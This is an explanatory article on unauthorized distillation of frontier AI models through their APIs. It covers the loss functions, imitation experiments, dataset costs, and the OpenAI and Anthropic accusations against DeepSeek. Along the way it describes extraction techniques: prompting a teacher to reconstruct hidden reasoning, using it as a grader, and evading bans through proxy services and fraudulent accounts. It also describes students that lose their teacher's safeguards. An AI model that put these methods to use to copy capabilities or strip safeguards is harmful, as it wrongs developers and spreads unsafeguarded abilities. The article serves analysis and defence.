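# Unauthorized distillation of frontier AI models through API access

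## What it means to distil a model through its API

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller, cheaper one. It became contentious when developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, began accusing competitors of using those models as teachers without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. A year later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of the same practice in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Three US agencies, including the FBI, then issued a joint advisory. According to Kobie (2026) in *What is AI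 distillation?*, the agencies called distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" but accused China-based companies of practising it maliciously and on an industrial scale.

### What a customer receives

Most customers use a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A request and its response make up an exchange. The model processes and generates text in units called tokens, each often part of a word, and the developer bills by the token. In a sample exchange from OpenAI's developer documentation, the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris."

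A customer of the Claude or GPT API has only the prompts they send and the responses they receive. They do not get the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Current models also write out a reasoning trace before they give a final answer, and this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI charges for those tokens but does not show them. Customers can ask for a summary instead, which for the question about France is about seventy words on why the reply should be short. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its API documentation, describes a similar arrangement. The customer receives either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer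 models, an empty field. Anthropic sends the full trace only in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can return it unchanged on the next turn of a conversation. Google likewise gives users of its Gemini models "thought summaries" in place of the raw text. Anthropic says that summarizing prevents misuse. One misuse that would worry a developer is distillation, because the full trace is better training material than the answer alone.

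### The original method: matching probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress large models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators to turn a model too cumbersome to serve to many users into one that needed less computation. They observed that the relative probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information about how it generalizes, and that a student model can learn from them. For example, a good image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot.

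The method works as follows. For each possible output $i$, which in a language model means each possible next token, the teacher computes a score $v_i$ and the student a score $z_i$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i$ for the teacher and $q_i$ for the student:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sums over $j$ run over all possible outputs. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and so makes the small probabilities large enough to matter in training. The student's weights then change, step by step, so as to reduce a loss:

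$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,\alpha\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log q_y^{(1)}$$

The sum in the first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the second term, $y$ is the correct answer, if it is known, and $q_y^{(1)}$ is the probability that the student gives it at temperature 1. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the second. The training signal from the softened probabilities shrinks as $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance.

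Suppose the answer to the question about France so far reads "The capital of France is". This example uses invented figures and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Teacher, $T=1$ | Teacher, $T=2$ | Student, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.98 | 0.861 | 0.60 |
| Lyon | 0.0196 | 0.122 | 0.10 |
| cheese | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.30 |

The slope of the sum with respect to each of the student's scores is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. A training step therefore raises the student's score for "Paris", lowers its score for "cheese" by about as much, and slightly raises its score for "Lyon". From one question, the student learns both the right answer and that "Lyon" is a more plausible wrong answer than "cheese".

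On a standard test of handwritten digits, this extra information cut a small student network's errors from 146 to 74, while its teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with every 3 removed from the student's training material. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed a good deal about what a 3 looks like.

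### What is left when the rival sees only text

A rival with only API access cannot compute $L_{\text{soft}}$, because the response does not contain the $p_i$. OpenAI's sample response has a field for log-probabilities, but it is empty. The rival receives one finished answer and has to train on that.

The mathematics for this case is older than the quarrel, and secrecy had nothing to do with it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, were compressing translation models whose probabilities they could read in full. They wanted the student to match the teacher over whole sentences instead of word by word, which calls for a sum over every sentence that the teacher might produce. Nobody can compute that sum. So they replaced it with a single sentence that the teacher actually generated, and the loss became

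$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q(\hat{y}\mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q(\hat{y}_k \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the teacher's answer, $K$ its length in tokens and $\hat{y}_k$ its $k$-th token. Each $q(\cdot)$ is the probability the student assigns to a token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The rival averages this loss over all the exchanges it has collected. When the student is a language model, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which means further training to reproduce example answers. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, reduces the procedure to two steps: the teacher translates the source texts, and the student trains on the translations. Neither step requires the student's developer to have the teacher's weights.

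In the French example, the student now sees only the text "The capital of France is Paris." At the last word the loss is $-\log q(\text{Paris})$. Reducing it raises the probability of "Paris" and lowers that of every other word, so the example no longer teaches the student that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "cheese".

A patient rival can get it back. Kim and Rush let the teacher search for its most probable sentence, but they point out in a footnote that one could also draw sentences at random from the teacher, since the sum that nobody can compute equals an average over such draws:

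$$-\sum_{t} p(t\mid x)\log q(t\mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p}\left[-\log q(\hat{y}\mid x)\right]$$

On the left, $t$ runs over all possible answers and $p(t\mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of giving answer $t$. The right side is the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over answers drawn from the teacher. An API that samples at temperature 1 supplies such answers, but copying through text takes many of them. With the probabilities in the table, "Lyon" would turn up about once in fifty answers and "cheese" once in 2,500, whereas a developer with access to the probabilities can read both figures from a single pass. A rival will usually do better to use its queries on new questions than on repeats of an old one.

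How much the student loses by this has to be tested. In Kim and Rush's translation tests, training on whole generated sentences worked better than word-by-word matching from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. These results show that text alone need not be a poor substitute, but they are weak evidence about a modern chatbot because they cover one narrow task, with a teacher and a student of the same design.

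### Three uses of a teacher

The simplest way to use a teacher is to have it write answers for the student to learn from. For example, the rival sends in programming problems, stores the solutions and fine-tunes the student on them with $L_{\text{text}}$. Each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and says that tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, revealed the copying.

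A teacher can also supply reasoning traces. The loss is the same, but $\hat{y}$ now includes the reasoning, so the student learns to produce the steps as well as the answer. Since the APIs withhold the real traces, the rival needs a substitute. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, noted that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model, but that o1's visible answers were laid out step by step, which might be enough to train a rival. A more direct method, which Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, is to show the teacher a completed response and ask it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The teacher then produces a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the response.

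Finally, the teacher can act as an examiner. In reinforcement learning the student makes attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The rival can send each attempt to the teacher along with a rubric, a list of marking criteria, and use the mark that comes back as the score. If the student answers the question about France with "Paris", with "Lyon" and with a paragraph on the Capetian kings, the teacher might give ten, zero and four. The quantity to increase is then

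$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}\sim q}\left[R(x,\tilde{y})\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is an attempt by the student and $R$ the teacher's mark for it. Here the student never imitates a sentence of the teacher's. It absorbs the teacher's judgement, and a filter that looks for copied wording in the student would find none. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading of this kind, and that distillers also have the teacher write the tasks on which the student will practise. One consequence for reading the accusations is that a count of exchanges lumps together long worked solutions and one-digit marks, so it is only a rough measure of how much a student has gained.

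### With permission and without

A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to train a small model on the answers of its own large one. According to Anthropic, all the frontier laboratories do this to offer their customers cheaper versions, and Nolan mentions models small enough for a mobile phone. Other companies can get permission by contract. For example, an insurer might pay for a licensed distillation service that lets it use the large model's answers to train a small model that sorts claims. Axios notes that developers can legitimately use distillation to improve their own applications.

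Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's developer has forbidden it, either in its terms of use or by refusing access. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission, and its commercial terms separately bar customers from using the service to train competing models, as Cornelißen (2026) sets out in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*. A start-up that trains a competing chatbot on either company's outputs would therefore breach its terms, even if it opened the account in its own name and paid every bill.

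A banned laboratory that returns under a false identity also deceives the developer about who it is. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says that laboratories there get in through proxy services, which resell access, hide who is using it, and replace accounts that Anthropic closes. The industry's vocabulary tends to blur the difference between such a laboratory and a start-up that buys access under its own name. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves the word "attack" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often through fraudulent accounts. By that definition the start-up is not an attacker, though its distillation is just as unauthorized.

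The exchange itself does not show which case it belongs to. Cornelißen recounts an anonymous, unconfirmed post from November 2026 in which someone claimed that their company had 24 hours to prove to Anthropic that it was not distilling Claude. The poster wrote that the company trained no models and that the likely trigger was a set of automated tests it ran whenever it changed its AI settings.

People disagree about whether distillation through an API is theft, because the copier is often a paying customer who takes only outputs that the developer served to someone, and not the model's weights. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. The developers' own use of other people's work also makes their complaints awkward. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion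 that the company had agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The developers reply that distillation gives a rival abilities that they paid to develop, for a fraction of the time and money, and that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Customers buy answers subject to conditions, and a customer who breaks them wrongs the developer even though nothing is missing from its servers, but it is unclear whether a court would enforce those conditions.

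## Experiments on how much can be copied from a model's answers

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the copying of models through their APIs to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt decision trees and small neural networks from a moderate number of queries. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used API queries to recover the weights of commercial language models, but only for a single layer. Experiments on distilling language models aim to train a student that can do what the teacher does, even if their weights are very different. Researchers want to know which of the teacher's abilities the student learns and how many answers that takes.

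### Students of ChatGPT

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, which made copying look easy. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on them. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and GPT-3.5's 89 times. Other groups soon made similar claims for their own models, and Vicuna's developers said it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies that kept their weights secret would soon lose their advantage.

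Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output from public sources, without sending it any requests: 50,000 shared conversations, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with bots on the chat platform Discord. They trained student models of three sizes on this material, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights to LLaMA with 13 billion, and varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

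About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal or better. But the students did not improve on tests with right and wrong answers, which covered exam questions in many subjects, facts from Wikipedia and short programming problems. On some tests they did worse than before they were trained on ChatGPT's output, and training on more of it did not help.

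A sample answer shows how both results can be true. The prompt asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. For instance, it said REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the critic is what actor-critic adds. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to rate the student's answer lower.

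Copying one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues started from ten factual questions with answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. Student models trained on these got much better at answering such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web during its original training than LLaMA had, and that a set of answers perhaps a thousand times smaller than that training material could not make up the difference. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding data. These results are good evidence about the student models of 2023, but weaker evidence about a rival that already has a strong base model and chooses its prompts carefully. The researchers thought imitation could save such a developer the work of writing high-quality training examples.

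### Learning from the working

Student models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned from finished text. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a model that reasons at length before it replies, researchers became interested in training students on the reasoning too. A reasoning trace for a hard mathematics problem includes failed attempts, checks, and changes of approach. A student can apply these habits to new problems, which it usually can't do with a memorized fact.

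By late November, a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had trained a student model, described in *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). They started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on ordinary solutions that a smaller OpenAI model had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained from o1. Because o1 hid its real reasoning traces, they had to prompt it to write out long reasoning in its visible answers. They did not publish the full procedure, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

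The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the student scored 87.2 percent, o1-preview 85.5 percent and o1-mini 90.0 percent. The claim that the student surpassed o1-preview on AIME rests on a difference of one problem, which could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was also already good at mathematics before distillation, and the comparison leaves out its earlier score, so it is hard to tell how many of the 13 correct solutions resulted from distilling o1.

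DeepSeek ran a much larger experiment in January 2025. The teacher was its own reasoning model, R1, so it could read the reasoning traces in full. According to The Sequence, R1 produced around 800,000 worked solutions, which DeepSeek filtered for correctness and readability. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on these solutions without reinforcement learning.

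According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.8 percent for R1 itself, and even the student with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored only 47 percent, about 25 points below the model of the same size trained on R1's reasoning traces. The result doesn't show that a rival could do as well with a closed model, because customers of a closed model don't get the traces.

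For a short time, Google showed customers the reasoning traces of a Gemini model. In early 2025, for a study known as s1, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected the model's traces for 1,000 carefully chosen questions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is the likely reason Google soon stopped showing the traces.

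A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model had probably learned the mathematics in its original training, and Gemini's traces probably taught it to work at length and check its work. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues found about base models, and it suggests that not everything a student can do after distillation came from its teacher. More examples still seem to help, since DeepSeek's student of the same size did far better with 800,000, although the two studies also used different teachers.

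As in 2023, training on another model's answers did not improve factual accuracy. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues selected about 5,000 of o1's mathematics solutions, had them translated into Chinese, and trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Although the training covered only mathematics, the model's scores on two collections of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, barely changed, from 10.6 to 10.4 percent, and its score on a Chinese test of general facts fell from 69.1 to 62.7.

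### Full traces or summaries

In October 2026 Anthropic published a test of how much worse a student model performs when it is trained only on summaries of its teacher's reasoning. A student trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8 percent with summarized reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem when its code changes pass the project's tests. The 8.6-point gap amounts to 43 problems.

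Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* reports a score of 88.6 percent for the teacher, citing Anthropic's documentation. The student with complete traces scored about 8 points lower than the teacher and the student with summaries about 17 points lower, so summarizing roughly doubled the gap. These gaps are approximate because scores on this test also depend on the software a model uses to read files and run commands.

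A student that was already a good programmer would have scored well without Claude's help, so the 80.4 percent does not measure how much of Claude's ability the student copied. The comparison does show that the form of the reasoning matters, even when the same model wrote it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, since it justifies withholding text that customers pay for.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, reports a similar finding. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive computer security, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), students that received exact traces outperformed those that received high-level summaries. OpenAI is concerned that such training also transfers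 skills useful for attacks. A programmer who can find a security hole in order to close it can usually work out how to exploit it, so a distiller's dataset could make a student more dangerous without containing any attacks. Huang and colleagues' mathematics students are a harmless example of training in one subject changing a model's performance in others.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a hidden trace is always worth having. The researchers trained some students on a reconstruction of the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model whose traces are hidden, and others on public reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They tested the students on JEEBench, a set of problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. A Qwen student scored 43.7 percent after training on either kind of reasoning. A Llama student scored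 28.9 percent with the reconstruction and 33.2 percent with R1's reasoning.

R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, which probably explains why the reconstruction brought no improvement. According to the study, reconstruction should help when the closed model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the rival can read freely. If so, hidden traces are most useful to a rival when the closed model's developer is far ahead of open-weight models, and become less useful as those models catch up.

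A student model can learn more when its teacher responds to the student's own attempts. In 2025 Alibaba reported that a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 after training on a larger model's answers, and 74.4 percent after the larger model had also guided the smaller one's attempts. That guidance used the larger model's probabilities, but *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) is one of several attempts to get a similar benefit from text alone. It warns that better methods of this kind can also carry a teacher's undesirable behaviour into cheaper models.

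### The price of a dataset

The cost of a set of answers is the number of examples, times the tokens in each, times the price per token. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are a useful size to start with. For the length, o1-preview used an average of 9,083 tokens on each AIME problem, so 10,000 is a reasonable round figure for hard questions. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists a price of $25 per million tokens, which is the rate for output. This gives

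$$800{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{25}{1{,}000{,}000} = 200{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Customers who can wait for the answers can send requests in batches at a 50 percent discount, which lowers the bill to $100,000. The table shows the undiscounted cost for other sizes and for a cheaper teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, at $4.50 per million output tokens. The last row uses the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February 2026.

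| Examples, at 10,000 output tokens each | Claude Opus 4.8, dollars | GPT-5.4 mini, dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 (the size of s1) | 250 | 45 |
| 800,000 (the size of DeepSeek's R1 dataset) | 200,000 | 36,000 |
| 16 million (the exchanges Anthropic counted) | 4,000,000 | 720,000 |

The assumed length is generous for ordinary questions. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* puts the cost of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, or less than two cents each, which would pay for at most about 3,850 output tokens per query. The estimate may be too low for long programming sessions, because the table leaves out the cost of input and a program that works through many steps resends much of the earlier conversation with every request. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Each trillion would cost $25 million at the output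 price of Opus 4.8, although much of that traffic was presumably input, which is cheaper.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and frontier models have since become more expensive to train. The dataset of 800,000 answers would cost 0.2 percent of $100 million, and the dataset of 16 million about 4 percent.

These percentages understate the distiller's total costs, because it needs more than the dataset. GPT-4's budget covered training a model from scratch, whereas the distiller starts with a base model that it or someone else has already paid to train. The distiller may also get less for its money than the table suggests, because most of the 10,000 tokens in each example could be hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but never sees. The $200,000 would then buy only answers and summaries, the kind of training material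 that gave Anthropic's student model the lower score. Still, these sums are small for a company that can afford to train a large model, so price alone is unlikely to deter it.

### Limits of copying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, describes distillation as moving capabilities into a smaller model "with minimal performance loss". That fits the best results with a capable student and a well-chosen task, but not the 2023 students, which picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge.

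Much of the difference comes from the base model. In the JEEBench experiment, the Qwen student scored about 10 points higher than the Llama student when both learned from R1's reasoning. A laboratory that cannot train or obtain a strong base model will get much less from the same answers. This is a smaller obstacle than in 2023, because anyone can now download open-weight models far better than LLaMA.

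Computing power limits some forms of copying more than others. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on the 8 billion tokens of the 800,000-example dataset would take a single H100 chip about a thousand hours, if it ran at 40 percent of its top speed. A company could rent that much chip time for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and cites this in defending American restrictions on selling them to China. The argument is stronger for larger students and other stages of training. A frontier-sized student needs more computing for every token, training the base model takes far more text, and reinforcement learning requires the student to generate many attempts.

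The student also learns mainly what its developer thought to ask about. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the number of calls a rival can make to the teacher from the number of distinct prompts it has available. A rival with a large budget but only a few thousand good programming problems will soon be paying for second and third answers to the same problems. To copy a model's abilities across medicine, law and every programming language, it would need suitable questions in all of them. A skill such as programming is far easier to copy, because good problems are plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

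Ma, Chen and colleagues point out in *From Patches to Trajectories* that a student model trained on a teacher's long programming sessions learns to imitate every step, including unfounded guesses and pointless repetition. Discarding failed sessions removes only some of these flaws, because a teacher can make mistakes for twenty steps and still fix the bug. If a developer keeps only the teacher's correct solutions, the student learns from better work than the teacher produces on average, and reinforcement learning can improve it further. Huang and colleagues' claim that a distilled model cannot surpass its teacher is therefore too strong as a general rule, although imitation alone gives the student no way to discover what the teacher never does.

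A distiller may not want to copy the teacher's safeguards. A student learns from its teacher to refuse dangerous requests only if the training data contains refusals, and someone collecting programming solutions has no reason to include any. Developers also run separate filters on their own servers to block requests or answers, which a student cannot copy because they are not part of the text it learns from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page for customers, warns that students can gain capabilities without the safeguards that Anthropic built against cyberattacks and weapons development.

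There is weaker evidence that distillation removes safeguards the student already has. Huang and colleagues put 600 safety questions to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct before and after training it on o1's answers to mathematics problems. The share of safe answers fell from 94.3 to 93.0 percent. Most of the drop came from one of the three sets of questions, where the score fell from 92 to 86.5 percent, while another set improved slightly. The training dataset was small and covered a harmless subject, and the student had already been through safety training, so the result may not apply to a large dataset of security work. In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. By October it was saying that such models had "in practice" lacked safeguards to match their abilities. The later wording fits the experiments better, because a distiller can add its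 own safety training if it spends the time and money.

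## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics tests, and DeepSeek's reported costs were a small fraction of what American companies were spending. On January 27, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value. OpenAI's accusation became public two days later. If DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models, its success was weaker evidence that a company could build a frontier model cheaply on its own.

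### What Microsoft and OpenAI reported

In the fall of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API and believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The two companies blocked suspicious accounts that fall, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

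Bloomberg described the data as "exfiltrated", a word that usually means the theft of files from inside a network. Here, the data was output that OpenAI's servers had sent to developer accounts. Bloomberg's sources thought the activity might breach OpenAI's terms or be a way around its limits on how much data a customer could obtain. They did not say how much data the accounts had obtained or how Microsoft had connected them to DeepSeek.

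On January 28, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. OpenAI was more cautious the next day, saying it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". It also told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, but Data Center Dynamics noted that it provided no proof. OpenAI declined to give details when asked. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

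An official and a company had therefore said that evidence existed, but the public had no log, sample prompt or count of requests. Reports differed on which model had benefited, as Data Center Dynamics took the claim to be about V3 while others concerned R1. Nolan pointed out that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done. OpenAI's logs could show which answers an account had received, but not whether anyone had trained a model on them.

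### DeepSeek's account of its training

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They attributed R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning.

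They first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had learned only to continue text. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Where the question had a definite answer, a program gave an attempt 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A smaller reward for correct formatting doesn't matter here. The training signal for attempt $i$, with mark $r_i$, was

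$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a signal of 1.73 and each wrong one a signal of −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. No other model's text enters the calculation.

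R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which human annotators and V3 had helped to rewrite. After another round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, which it also used to train its smaller student models. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that an intermediate version of R1 had solved. The other 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers in that data and human annotators checked them. A final round of reinforcement learning followed. If this account is complete, DeepSeek used only its own models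 as teachers during fine-tuning.

A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes V3-Base's training data as "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. But DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the last part of this initial training, when developers often use their best material. In a statement collected in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek also says that it licenses data from outside suppliers. A supplier could have passed on chatbot text even if DeepSeek never sent OpenAI a request.

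DeepSeek's denial is also narrow. As Scientific American reports it, the statement to the referees covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It would still be true if DeepSeek had trained on ordinary chat answers from OpenAI, used an OpenAI model to grade R1's attempts, or taken reasoning from another company's model. According to the technical accounts, DeepSeek used its own models for most of these jobs. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", but DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check the denial or the technical accounts.

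### OpenAI's memo to Congress

OpenAI was much more definite a year after its first statement. In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI said DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to extract results for training the next generation of R1, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026).

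In the memo, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. It also said it knew that employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. These claims are more specific than OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models, but neither includes a date, a number of requests or the name of a student model. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

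Just Security treats the memo as corroborating what Anthropic reported later that month about DeepSeek's use of Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate logs, so their agreement is some evidence that the accusation is true, but both compete with DeepSeek and want the US government to act.

By April, one witness, Yusuf Mahmood, was stating the accusation as fact in testimony to the committee. He wrote that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack in early 2025 to create R1, and that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve the model. The R1 paper does describe outside material, such as contest problems and web pages, but it doesn't describe training R1 on answers collected from OpenAI. The timing is also doubtful, because R1 came out on January 20, 2025, so any data collection for it would have had to happen mostly in 2024.

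### Deliberate copying, the open web or reinforcement learning

Three things could explain R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models: DeepSeek deliberately collected their answers, R1's training data included ChatGPT text from the web, or R1 developed similar abilities through reinforcement learning. More than one can be true, because each could apply to a different stage of training.

The dates help distinguish training on ChatGPT text found on the web from training on answers collected through the API. *DeepSeek-R1* gives July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and Microsoft saw the suspicious traffic that fall. If the July date is right, V3-Base could have learned from older ChatGPT text on the web, but not from o1's answers or the traffic Microsoft saw. Answers collected that fall could only have been useful in later stages, such as fine-tuning V3 or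 R1. Web crawling cannot explain the API traffic, since it doesn't require an OpenAI account.

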